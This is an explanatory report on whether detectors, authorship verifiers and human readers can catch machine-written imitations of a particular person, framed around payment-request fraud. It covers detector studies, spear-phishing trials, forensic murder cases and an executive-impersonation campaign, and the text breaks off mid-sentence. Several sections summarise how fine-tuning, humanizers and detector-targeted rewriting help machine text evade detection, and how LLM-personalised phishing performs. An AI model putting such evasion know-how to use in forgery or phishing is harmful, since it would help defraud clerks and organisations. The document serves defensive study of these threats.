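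Chakraborty and colleagues calculate that the number of texts needed for detection grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two sources. A forger who halves this distance makes the defender collect about four times as many texts, but detection remains possible unless the sources are identical. Longer texts also help because each one provides more evidence.

In one experiment, the AUROC of a simple word-counting classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one. If the scores are normally distributed, a second, equally informative passage should raise the AUROC to only about 0.81, so the rearranged training data may have helped in some other way. In other tests, the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the texts got longer or more numerous. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered detection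 by about 15 per cent, but detection still improved with length.

The basic calculation assumes that the texts are independent. Chakraborty and colleagues also worked out the case where the texts are dependent and the defender needs more of them. For example, five emails about the same invoice repeat the same phrases, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated emails.

It also assumes all the texts come from the same source, which is a bigger problem for the clerk. The clerk can pool the messages if a fraudster runs an entire fake account, because every message is a forgery. But if the fraudster breaks into the manager's mailbox and adds one message to a real conversation, pooling would hide the forgery among genuine emails.

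### Imitations from five sample passages

In July 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a direct test of how commercial detectors handle imitation. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words, five by each of 99 authors. A third of the authors were bloggers, a third wrote short fiction and a third were scientists. All the passages dated from before 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any of them.

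Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each imitated every author. Each model read five of the author's passages and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose. Epoch AI reduced that piece to a basic instruction, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog, and the same model wrote a second piece from the instruction alone. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted texts on matching subjects.

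Epoch AI ran all the texts through three detectors. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on human and machine writing. GPTZero relies on how predictable the words are and how much this varies within the text. The first two columns of figures below are counts, and the rest are the shares of imitations that each detector missed.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Plain machine texts missed | Imitations missed | Blogs | Fiction | Scientific writing |
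|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% | 4% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 11% | 6% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 18% | 19% | 5% | 29% |

The detectors caught nearly all the plain texts, but they missed more when the same models wrote on the same subjects with an author's passages to work from. The newness of the models therefore does not explain the misses.

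The share of machine texts a detector catches minus the share of human texts it wrongly flags cannot exceed TV, so these results give a rough minimum for TV. Pangram caught every plain text and flagged no human ones, which puts TV close to 1 for passages of this length. TV is at least about 0.9 for the imitations and about 0.75 for the scientific ones. Although theory limits detection, chatbots in 2026 were still far from the point at which that limit would make detection hopeless, even when they imitated someone.

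The worst-performing detector varied by model. Pangram missed 20 per cent of Gemini's imitations but only 5 per cent of Claude's and GPT-5.5's. Originality.ai's highest miss rate was 27 per cent, for GPT-5.5. Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages of Gemini's scientific writing, the highest rate for any combination of detector, model and type of writing. With so few passages, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds.

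The strict conventions of scientific prose might leave less room for human and machine writing to differ, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because the detectors missed at most one of the 99 plainly prompted scientific texts. The sample passages must have contributed, perhaps by supplying an author's technical phrasing for the models to reuse. Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of the Gemini model in this test, had copied many of the reviewers' sentences in Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, and copied human sentences should look human to a detector. Epoch AI scored the imitations only with detectors, so its results cannot show whether copying contributed or how closely the imitations resembled the authors' writing.

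The miss rates also depend on how one counts a third verdict, "Mixed", which Pangram and GPTZero give to texts they judge to be part human and part machine. Epoch AI counted it as a miss because every machine text in the test was entirely machine-written. If "Mixed" counted as a detection, Pangram's miss rate for imitations would fall from 10 to 6 per cent and GPTZero's from 11 to 9 per cent. This would have added no false positives here, since neither detector called any human passage "Mixed", but it could add many elsewhere. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which includes essays that applicants submitted before the release of ChatGPT, Pangram had a much higher false positive rate when "Mixed" counted as machine writing. GPTZero's rate rose only slightly with this change alone, but about tenfold when low-confidence verdicts counted as well.

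### Detection without imitation

A year earlier, the best detector had seemed almost perfect. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested the same three commercial products and an open-source classifier on 1,992 human passages, from Amazon reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000. Four language models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. The prompt told them to keep the substance and line of argument but avoid the original's wording and distinctive linguistic features, which is nearly the opposite of imitating the author.

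Pangram's false positive rate was at most 0.75 per cent in every kind of text, and its miss rate was at most 2 per cent. The open-source classifier, built to detect GPT-2, flagged 31 to 78 per cent of the human passages as AI-written.

These figures make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each detector and each kind of text using the same passages they used to measure the errors. When they instead fixed the threshold at a score of 0.5, Pangram still flagged no human passages and missed between 1 and 3 per cent of the machine texts. Originality.ai missed between 3 and 37 per cent, depending on which model wrote them.

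Setting a detector to produce fewer false positives makes it miss more machine text. Jabarian and Imas therefore suggest that an organisation first decide what rate of false positives it can accept, then set every detector's threshold to meet that cap and compare how much machine text each one misses. In their test, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5 per cent without missing many more machine texts.

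The results for passages under 50 words are the most relevant to the clerk, since a request for payment may be only two sentences long. On short AI-written reviews and blog extracts, Pangram missed at most 7 per cent and GPTZero up to 20 per cent. Originality.ai returned no score for some of these passages. Epoch AI's imitations were ten times as long as these passages, and none of these studies tested imitations as short as a typical email.

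General-purpose chatbots have since become detectors too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed models one document at a time and asked who wrote it. On about 36,000 documents, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97 per cent of the fully machine-written texts, the same share as the newest version of Pangram. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram.

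On a smaller sample of 860 documents, models also had to judge who had supplied the ideas. The share of documents for which a model got both answers right rose from 27 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024 to 91 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. As language models have improved, they have also become better at recognising machine text, which Sadasivan and colleagues' forecast did not take into account. But the documents were mostly ordinary machine text and rewritten or polished human drafts, so the high scores may not extend to imitations of a particular author.

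### Close in style but easy to predict

A text can match a person's style and still look machine-made. *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?* (Jemama and Kumar, 2025) measured both properties in essays that five open-weight models wrote in imitation of students' writing styles. An authorship verifier accepted between 91 and 100 per cent of the imitations when the model had two paragraphs by the student, but fewer than 7 per cent when the model had only statistics about the student's style, such as punctuation ratios and common word pairs.

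The high acceptance rates are weak evidence of imitation. Jemama and Kumar trained the verifier to recognise a shared author using the first and last 500 words of the same essay. These excerpts share a subject and vocabulary as well as an author, so the verifier may have learned to recognise more than style. Zeng and Nini used separate documents for their known and questioned texts, and found that most imitations failed.

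Jemama and Kumar also used GPT-2, independently of the verifier, to measure the texts' perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the words well. The human essays had an average perplexity of 29.5 and the machine texts 15.2. A detector that classed every text scoring below 20 as machine-written would have correctly identified about 90 per cent of the machine texts, but it would also have mislabelled 10 to 15 per cent of the human essays.

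Jemama and Kumar conclude that matching a style and escaping detection are separate matters, but their figures suggest some connection. The texts that Llama 3.3 wrote from statistics alone had an average perplexity of 8.9, and adding a one-paragraph sample of the author's writing raised this to 17.5. For Llama 4 Scout the average rose from 10.5 to 19.9. The sample closed between 40 and 50 per cent of the gap to the human essays for both models, and a second paragraph did not narrow the gap further. This fits Epoch AI's finding that samples make machine text harder to detect, though it can usually still be detected.

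Low perplexity is compatible with Zeng and Nini's observation that GPT-4o's imitations had a more varied vocabulary than the real authors. A text can contain many different words even if a language model assigns each of them a high probability in its context.

Classifier-guided decoding might affect predictability more directly than a prompt does, since stronger steering with TRACE made the text less probable under another language model. Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 study by Dubois and colleagues in which minor changes to sampling settings severely reduced detectors' accuracy. Steering alters token sampling more than those changes did, so it might help a text evade a detector that relies on predictability, but none of these studies tested this. A trained classifier or a human reader could also recognize a strongly steered text by its unnatural wording.

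### Text written to fool detectors

In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) examined deliberate attempts to escape detection, which the imitators in these tests did not make. They collected several published evasion methods, including paraphrasing and training a model to produce text that a chosen detector rates as human.

Some of these methods worked against detectors that rely on predictability. Training a model against one such detector, Fast-DetectGPT, lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.35. A value below 0.5 means the detector usually rated machine text as more human than text written by people.

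The detector StyleDetect held up much better. It computes an authorship embedding of a text and compares it with the embeddings of 100 texts by the language model, which is in effect authorship verification with the machine as the suspected author. Its AUROC averaged 0.95 across the evasion methods, and training a model specifically to evade it lowered the figure only from 0.97 to 0.96. Because the 100 examples gave StyleDetect an advantage over the other detectors, Rivera Soto and colleagues gave the same examples to a program that compared meaning instead of style. That program averaged 0.73, which suggests that the style features mattered more than the examples.

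Rivera Soto and colleagues think the usual evasion methods fail against StyleDetect because there is no generic human style, so a model that merely avoids sounding like a machine does not end up sounding like any particular person. Copying a particular person's style is not enough to evade detection either. TinyStyler, the rewriting model compared with A3S earlier, lowered StyleDetect's AUROC from 0.98 to 0.87 but raised that of Binoculars, a predictability-based detector, from 0.79 to 0.92.

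They then built a rewriting system to imitate a specific author while avoiding detection. On single texts, it evaded every detector they tried, including StyleDetect. Pooling several texts improved detection, as Chakraborty and colleagues had predicted. Rewritten blog extracts became detectable in batches of five, but rewritten Reddit comments remained hard to detect in batches of up to 50, which is more messages than most fraud victims will have available.

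The same divide between ordinary and determined users appears with commercial "humanizers", services that rewrite machine text to look human. Jabarian and Imas passed their machine texts through one, StealthGPT. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer texts, while GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories. But in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), which used scientific abstracts and a different procedure, Pangram and GPTZero both missed more than 96 per cent of the humanized rewrites. A detector's success against one evasion tool therefore does not reliably predict its success against another.

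### False alarms among many genuine messages

Error rates from Epoch AI's test of Originality.ai on imitations can be applied to the earlier example of false alarms in an office's email. The detector missed about 18 per cent of the imitations and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the human-written texts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are machine imitations of colleagues and that people wrote the rest themselves. At those rates, the detector would catch 82 imitations but also flag 396 of the 9,900 genuine messages, so only about 17 per cent of the flagged messages would be imitations.

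Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages in that test, but a true false positive rate of up to 0.6 per cent would be reasonably consistent with this result. If a detector wrongly flags a share p of human texts, the probability that it flags none of 495 independent texts is (1 − p)⁴⁹⁵, which is about 5 per cent for p = 0.6 per cent.

Even 0.6 per cent may be too low, because Epoch AI took five passages from each author. A detector that flags one passage by an unusual writer will probably flag the other four too. In the extreme case where all of an author's passages get the same verdict, the test contains only 99 independent cases, and its results would be consistent with a true rate of up to 3 per cent.

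Desai and colleagues ran the newest Pangram on a larger sample of 9,687 English texts by human writers, and again it flagged none. By the same calculation, its false-positive rate on texts like these is probably below 0.03 per cent. They had first removed texts of doubtful origin, such as old web pages with machine-written summaries attached, so Pangram could make more errors on the messages in an ordinary inbox.

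The table applies these rates to the 10,000 messages. The first row uses Originality.ai's figures. The other rows assume a detector that misses 10 per cent of imitations, as Pangram did.

| False positive rate | Basis | Imitations caught | Genuine messages flagged | Imitations among flagged messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 19 errors in 495 passages | 82 | 396 | 17% |
| 3% | No errors for 99 authors, upper limit | 90 | 297 | 23% |
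| 0.6% | No errors in 495 passages, upper limit | 90 | 59 | 60% |
| 0.03% | No errors in 9,687 texts, upper limit | 90 | 3 | 97% |

Averages can also hide differences between kinds of writing. Of Originality.ai's 19 false alarms, 16 were for fiction, where it flagged about one human passage in ten. Yet The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* mentions an earlier test by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, in which Originality.ai recognised human texts reliably. Because results can vary with the kind of writing, an office would learn more from running a detector on its own old emails than from any published average.

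The example assumes that people write all their genuine messages themselves, which is probably its least realistic assumption. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24 per cent of web pages contained machine-generated or machine-edited text in August 2026. These studies give no comparable figure for office email, but suppose a chatbot drafted a quarter of the 9,900 genuine messages. A detector that flagged all of these and no human writing would flag 2,475 genuine messages alongside the 90 imitations. Every flag would be correct, but fewer than 4 per cent of the flagged messages would be imitations.

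Light editing causes the same difficulty. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but it flagged 64 per cent of them after a language model had lightly edited them. GPTZero flagged 38 per cent of the edited abstracts. A detector could therefore repeatedly flag a manager who has a chatbot correct the grammar of every email, but it would miss a fraudster who uses an effective humanizer. Geng and Poibeau recommend treating a detector's result as a reference and not as decisive proof, which is sound advice for a single email.

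### Combining a detector with a verifier

The clerk's office could run both kinds of test on the same email. The results can combine in four ways, and each combination has both an innocent and a suspicious explanation.

| | Verifier: same author | Verifier: different author |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector: machine** | A close machine imitation, a genuine email that a chatbot polished, or a false alarm about the manager's own prose | A typical prompted imitation, or a genuine email that a chatbot drafted in its own style |
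| **Detector: human** | Most likely the manager's own writing, but possibly a skilled human forgery or a machine imitation that passed both tests | Another person, who may be an impostor or an authorised assistant. Possibly the manager in an unusual mood, or a machine imitation that the detector missed |

Most forgeries made only by prompting a chatbot should fall in the top right cell, since verifiers usually reject them and detectors usually flag them. Jamie Starbuck's emails in his wife's name belong in the bottom right cell. Jemama and Kumar's imitations mostly fall in the top left cell. Their verifier accepted nearly all of those written from two sample paragraphs, and a perplexity threshold would have caught most of the machine texts.

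A forgery in the bottom left cell has passed both tests. Gupta and Ishihara's verifier accepted 32.5 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations, and Pangram missed 20 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. If the errors were independent, about 6.5 per cent of such imitations would pass both tests. But they may well not be independent, because a sentence copied from the manager's old emails makes a forgery look both more like the manager and more human. If every imitation that passed the detector also passed the verifier, the figure would be 20 per cent. The two error rates come from different models and different kinds of text, so only a test that ran a verifier and a detector on the same imitations could establish the real figure.

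For some writers, a single chatbot may soon be able to do both jobs. In Desai and colleagues' experiments, Claude Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69 per cent of comments by very active Reddit users without comparison samples. This worked only for people whose writing the model had probably seen in training. A related model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly attributed none of 91 stories by unfamiliar authors. A manager who has published little would be equally unfamiliar, so the office would still need a verifier and a set of the manager's emails.

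Tests that correctly return "human" and "same author" can still miss one kind of fraud. A fraudster with access to the mailbox can take a real payment request that the manager wrote last year, change the account number to their own and send it again. Both verdicts would be correct because the manager wrote nearly every word.

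## Tests with human readers

A clerk's chance of spotting a forged payment request by reading it depends on what the clerk notices and how well the clerk knows the manager's writing. Researchers have tested strangers, professional writers, employees and close friends, and the results depend heavily on the reader.

Readers who don't know the supposed writer can judge only whether a text seems human. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) reports that 4,600 people read job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles, and correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written them 52.2 per cent of the time. Some took grammatical errors as a sign of a poor machine and others as a sign of a fallible person. The review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which 63 university lecturers did slightly better, recognising 57 per cent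 of machine-written academic passages and 64 per cent of human ones.

### Imitations of well-known authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and machine imitations of 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami. The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing, who earned $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers, which contained 20 excerpts by the imitated author, a description of that author's style and an outline of the passage to write.

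Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one, and trained the copy to reproduce the excerpt from its description. They kept the test passages out of the training data.

The readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public. They had to choose between two unlabeled imitations, one written by a human and one by a machine. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine. The figures for prompting are converted from the published odds ratios.

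| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Expert writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The odds ratios sound more dramatic than these percentages. For the experts' judgements of style after fine-tuning, the ratio is 8.16, which means that the experts chose the machine text about three times in four. The ratio is the odds of choosing the machine text (0.74/0.26, or about 2.85) divided by the odds of choosing the human one (0.26/0.74, or about 0.35).

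Fine-tuning therefore reversed the experts' preference. It also gave the models more material to work from, because they were trained on an author's complete works, while the human imitators had 20 excerpts and whatever they had already read.

The detectors also missed nearly all the fine-tuned texts. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted texts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones, and GPTZero's rate fell from 91 per cent to zero. Neither flagged any human excerpt. There were only 30 fine-tuned texts, one per author, so Pangram's 3 per cent is a single text. A detector that catches one text in ten would still miss all 30 about 4 per cent of the time. Even so, fine-tuning evaded detection far better than putting sample passages in the prompt did in Epoch AI's later test, where Pangram missed 10 per cent of the imitations.

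This is partly because fine-tuning removed habits that Pangram scored as machine-like and the experts disliked. The experts tended to reject the prompted texts that Pangram scored as most machine-like, and the number of clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of this effect. After fine-tuning, clichés contributed close to zero. General readers did not penalise machine-like text, whether it came from prompting or fine-tuning.

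Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. Authors with more published text were not easier to imitate. But at the prices Chakrabarty and colleagues assumed, even the cheapest model would have been trained on nearly a million tokens of text. Few managers have written that much, so we can infer little from the experiment about what a forger could do with a few hundred emails.

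### Preference and belief

For the style question, these readers saw the author's original passage and chose the better of two imitations. They had to pick one even if they found both poor, and they could do so without believing that Atwood had written either. Testing belief would require mixing the imitations with genuine passages the readers didn't know and asking, for each passage, whether the author wrote it.

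The question about quality is an even less direct measure of who readers believe wrote the text. General readers were evenly split on whether the prompted machine text or the human text was closer to the author's style, but they more often found the machine text better written.

In *The Wade Test*, Choudhury, Vanneste and Zohrehvand (2024) did ask about belief, in a setting much closer to the clerk's. Employees of a firm read answers from their chief executive and from an AI trained on the executive's past communications, and judged which were which. They correctly identified the AI's answers 59 per cent of the time and mistook the rest for the executive's own.

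The employees also rated answers as less helpful when they thought the AI had written them, whether or not it had. In a second study, a general audience gave lower ratings to answers labelled as AI-written, regardless of the real source. Blind preferences like those in the literary experiment may therefore change once readers form a view about who wrote the text.

### Conversations with an imitated friend

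In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), the judges knew the person the machine was imitating. The 114 participants held three-minute text chats with either an acquaintance or a model playing that acquaintance. Twelve people let the researchers use their identities and message histories. The participants knew that they might be talking to a machine. After each chat, they rated their partner from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human).

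The prompted models received a sample conversation of 15 to 38 messages. The fine-tuned models were 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 trained on the person's past messages. Most models also had a memory system, which summarised the person's message history and looked up relevant events during the chat. Half the conversation topics were general, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and half were personal, such as a favourite holiday.

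| Chat partner | Passed as the real person | Rating, general topics | Rating, personal topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted, with memory | 5.4% | 2.33 | 1.82 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted, with memory | 25.0% | 2.79 | 3.06 |
| Llama, 500 training examples, with memory | 25.4% | 3.08 | 2.53 |
| Llama, 4,000 training examples, with memory | 35.1% | 2.81 | 4.11 |
| Llama, full message history, no memory | 42.1% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
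| Llama, full message history, with memory | 44.4% | 3.19 | 4.17 |
| The real person | 70.5% | 4.39 | 5.05 |

The participants mistook their real acquaintances for machines almost 30 per cent of the time, so their verdicts were weak evidence. They judged the real person to be human 70.5 per cent of the time and the best model 44.4 per cent of the time, which made a verdict of "human" only 1.6 times as likely for the person as for the model. A verdict of "machine" was only 1.9 times as likely for the model as for the person.

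The table also helps separate the effects of style and shared knowledge. With the memory system in place, increasing the training data from 500 examples to the full history raised the pass rate by 19 percentage points. Adding the memory system to the fully trained model raised it by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. Memory improved ratings on personal topics from 3.50 to 4.17, but ratings on general topics fell from 3.48 to 3.19, partly because the model sometimes forced remembered details into conversations where they didn't belong.

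This suggests that learning to write like the person contributed more than looking up facts about them. The two aren't fully separated, though, because a model trained on a person's messages learns some of their style and some facts about them.

Prompted models were recognizable because their writing was too polished and enthusiastic. Fine-tuned models sounded more natural but sometimes changed the subject or their opinion abruptly. Participants who asked about current events or their partner's surroundings consistently identified the machine. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work, because the models stayed in character.

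How often participants texted with the person being impersonated mattered more for detection than how close they were. Even siblings had trouble if they rarely texted each other. A clerk who emails with the manager every day might therefore be harder to fool than the manager's brother. However, Shi and colleagues did not test workplace email, and most participants were computer science students in their early twenties.

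### Friends and strangers judging the same person

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected about ten years of private messages from one volunteer, who also answered 60 questions. They used the messages to build five versions of a small language model, each in a different way, and had every version answer the same questions. Seven of the volunteer's friends and five strangers then ranked the six replies to each question by how likely they were to be the volunteer's. The strangers had only a short profile to go on.

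The friends ranked the volunteer's real reply first more often than any other. The strangers preferred the replies of a model that could look up old messages but had not been trained on them. The friends found this kind of model among the least convincing. In one example, the volunteer chose big cities over small ones without hesitation, while the model wrote that it leaned toward cities but sometimes wanted the quiet of a small town. A stranger has no reason to doubt such a balanced answer, but a friend may know that the volunteer doesn't talk that way.

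Guo and colleagues also found that fine-tuning helped most in everyday chat, where tone and brevity matter, while looking up old messages helped most with opinions. This finding fits the pattern in IMPersona but comes from a single volunteer.

Friends do not reliably recognise each other in a text chat, even when no machine is involved. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had groups of three friends play a game in which one impersonated another in a text chat and the third had to pick out the real person. The third player was right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. Those who chose wrongly were still 72 per cent confident on average. The players had to discuss a set topic, such as rescuing an elephant from a skyscraper, and could not ask unrelated personal questions that would have exposed the impersonator.

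Wellyanto and colleagues built an imitation of the lead author by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro extracts from his old messages, a personality profile, notes on his style and an autobiography. His friends, who did not know that a machine was taking part, chose it over a friend imitating him in 7 of 10 rounds, and chose him over the machine in 13 of 20. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and in the second test he was answering two chats at once. The study therefore cannot establish whether the machine was more convincing than his friends or less convincing than him.

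The interviews afterwards are more informative. Suspicious friends often complained that the machine overdid the author's real habits. It used too many emojis, opened three messages with the same greeting, and wrote "let's gooooo" near the start of a conversation, when he tends to write it at the end. The A3S rewrite with random capitals had the same fault. The machine also missed shared history. The author mentioned New Orleans, where he and one of the players had been to a bachelor party, but the machine, given the same exchange, did not refer to it.

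### Spear-phishing trials

The readers in all these experiments were paying close attention to the writing, which people usually don't do when reading their email. Phishing is sending deceptive messages to obtain money, passwords or access, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. Phishing trials come closer to ordinary email reading because they measure whether people click a link.

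*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial with 101 participants, mostly from universities. An AI tool searched the web for information about each target and wrote a tailored email. Of the people who received the AI's emails, 54 per cent clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56 per cent when a person checked the AI's work and 12 per cent for ordinary spam. With about 25 people per group, the true rate for the AI's emails could be between roughly a third and three quarters. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click.

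The senders were invented strangers, such as a research coordinator proposing a collaboration. The trial therefore tested whether a relevant offer attracts clicks, not whether people trust a message that sounds like someone they know. About 40 per cent of those who explained their reaction to the AI's emails said the personal details had increased their trust. The sender was the most common reason for suspicion.

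Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial, with about 7,700 recipients, as part of a university's security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). The click rate was 3.9 per cent for generic phishing emails, 10.0 per cent for emails personalised by a language model, and 24.2 per cent for emails personalised by people. The model's emails cost about three cents each. Unlike Heiding and colleagues, they found a large gap between machine and human personalisation, though they used only open models on their own computers and made little effort to optimise the prompts.

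*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) examined how personal detail affects people's responses to phishing emails. In the study, 180 American workers rated emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The first level of detail named only the workplace. The next levels added the worker's name and job title, then their duties, and finally a colleague and a shared project. Each further level raised the average rating by 2.4 points out of 100 and the odds that a worker would say they would click by 28 per cent. Wrong or vague details made the workers more suspicious. The workers knew that every message was simulated phishing, so their answers may not match what they would do at work.

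None of these trials varied how closely a message matched a known sender's style while keeping everything else the same. Francia and colleagues let GPT-4o choose the sender and tone, and Czybik and colleagues varied only the targeting and whether a person or a machine wrote the email. The trials show that relevant content can make people click, but not whether a clerk is more likely to pay an invoice when the request sounds like the manager.

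To test this directly, researchers would send the same request, with the same name and facts, once in the manager's style and once in neutral business prose. A third version in another colleague's style would show whether the manager's own habits matter or whether any informal voice works as well. If imitation raised the click rate from 10 to 13 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,800 recipients per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

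*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) collected ratings of emails because sending them to the people they targeted would also have raised substantial ethical concerns. The review *SoK* (2025) points out, however, that people's judgements of whether a message is credible or machine-written do not show whether they would avoid doing what the attacker wants. An organisation could test this directly within its own security training, with the consent of the manager whose style it imitates.

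### Human and machine judges

On ordinary machine text, a good detector such as Pangram makes very few errors, while the strangers in the 2022 experiments did little better than guessing. The literary experiment showed that detectors lose much of this advantage when someone has fine-tuned the model on an author's work. Readers in that experiment did not judge which texts a machine had written, so the results don't show whether people would have noticed what Pangram missed.

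A more basic difference is that a person reading an email mostly notices whether anything seems wrong, while authorship verification checks for the manager's own habits. A bland, competent email can therefore satisfy a reader but fail verification because nothing in it is characteristic of the manager. Most of the models that Gupta and Ishihara tested wrote fluent reviews that were very far from the target author's writing, as measured by LUAR.

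Readers also rely on a few noticeable habits, such as emojis, greetings and favourite phrases. In Wellyanto and colleagues' game, most groups mentioned only four of twelve kinds of clue, including word choice and visible habits like emojis and typos. A verifier can combine many clues that are too weak for anyone to notice. For example, 100 independent clues that each favour another author by a factor of only 1.05 together favour that author by a factor of about 130. A forger who copies the manager's greeting and sign-off may convince the clerk but leave most of these small clues unchanged.

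A clerk may also catch a recycled email that passes a verifier, because the clerk may know that the manager is on holiday or that the office paid the supplier last week. Verifiers have no access to such facts, and IMPersona found that questions about present circumstances most reliably exposed the machines.

People can also judge from much less text. The chats in IMPersona averaged six or seven messages, counting both sides, which is too little for most stylometric tests. None of these studies gave the same imitations to both acquaintances and a verifier, so it is unknown how many of the messages that fooled a friend would also have passed verification.

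## Fraud and impersonation outside the laboratory

In several British murder cases, the killer sent messages from the victim's phone or email account to make people believe the victim was still alive. These killers did not use language models, but like anyone who uses persona steering to deceive, they had to sound like one particular person, often to readers who had known that person for years.

### Killers who wrote as their victims

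Jenny Nicholl disappeared on 30 June 2005, and texts continued to arrive from her phone. The linguist Malcolm Coulthard compared them with how Nicholl and her former lover, David Hodgson, usually texted. Nicholl wrote "im" and "ive", while Hodgson wrote "i am" and "ave". She wrote "my" and "off" where he wrote "me" and "of". Both used "2" for "to", but she left no space on either side and he left one after it. In February 2008 a court convicted Hodgson of her murder.

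The forensic linguist Tim Grant, in *How text-messaging slips can help catch murderers*, writes that Hodgson probably wrote the texts. Coulthard concluded only that Nicholl was unlikely to have written them and that Hodgson was one of a small group of possible authors. Coulthard's wording is safer, because plenty of people write "me" for "my". To single out Hodgson, a linguist would need to know how many other people shared his habits.

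Coulthard had given similar evidence about Danielle Jones, who disappeared in 2001. Her uncle, Stuart Campbell, probably wrote the last texts from her phone. Grant's *TXT 4N6* describes a third case, from 2009, in which a husband sent texts from his wife's phone to disguise when and how she had died.

Jamie Starbuck made a more deliberate attempt at imitation when he emailed his wife Debbie's family and friends in her name. Roemling and Grieve (2024) describe in *Forensic Authorship Analysis* how his use of semicolons identified him. Jamie used few semicolons in his own emails, and Debbie used many in hers. The disputed emails contained even more than Debbie's, so a count alone would have suggested that Jamie had not written them. But the grammatical pattern of the semicolons matched his. The analysts concluded that he had deliberately used semicolons more often to sound like her but had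 not noticed how she used them.

Starbuck overdid a real habit of the person he was imitating, as the chatbot in Wellyanto and colleagues' game did with emojis. Showing a habit far more often than the target does is suspicious, but it is weak evidence alone because a writer's habits can change with mood or circumstances. The grammatical pattern was stronger evidence because Starbuck seems to have been unaware of it.

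The semicolons made Jamie a more likely writer than Debbie, but they could not rule out a third person who used semicolons as he did. They also could not show that Debbie was dead or that Jamie had killed her.

An analyst who knows whom the police suspect may also look harder for resemblances to that person's writing. In 2004, anti-terrorism officers in London told Grant that they would have to release a suspect within forty hours unless they could prove he had written a particular document. Grant admits in *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis* to having compromised the analysis before it began.

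The risk is greater when analysts choose features to suit the case instead of using a list fixed in advance. Someone who checks 40 habits, each with an even chance of matching an innocent suspect, can expect about 20 matches. In *The Starbuck Case*, Grant and Grieve (2022) describe dividing their work to limit this bias. They restricted the flow of texts to Grieve, who did the analysis, and Grant wrote the expert report. They think such precautions reduce the bias but may never remove it.

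### A million emails in executives' names

Each of these killers imitated one person. In the fraud campaign that Microsoft (2026) described on 10 September, attackers impersonated executives at many companies using much the same script. Between 3 and 5 August, they sent more than a million emails, 88 per cent of them to users in the United States. The emails asked accounts departments to pay nearly $50,000 by ACH, a US bank transfer system.

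Each email appeared to come from the chief executive or another senior officer of the recipient's company, whose name was in the sender field, the reply field and the signature. In a short message, the supposed executive approved the "invoice below" and offered to send a PDF version. A detailed forged invoice followed the signature, made out to the company and the executive, for a subscription to ServiceNow, a business software company. Under the invoice, the attackers had added two forged emails in which the executive and ServiceNow's president discussed the purchase.

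Microsoft found no sign that the attackers had broken into ServiceNow or any other company they impersonated. On 31 July, three days before the first emails, the attackers registered a web domain resembling ServiceNow's. They sent the emails through accounts at several outside email services.

Microsoft lists several signs that the attackers used AI to build the template:

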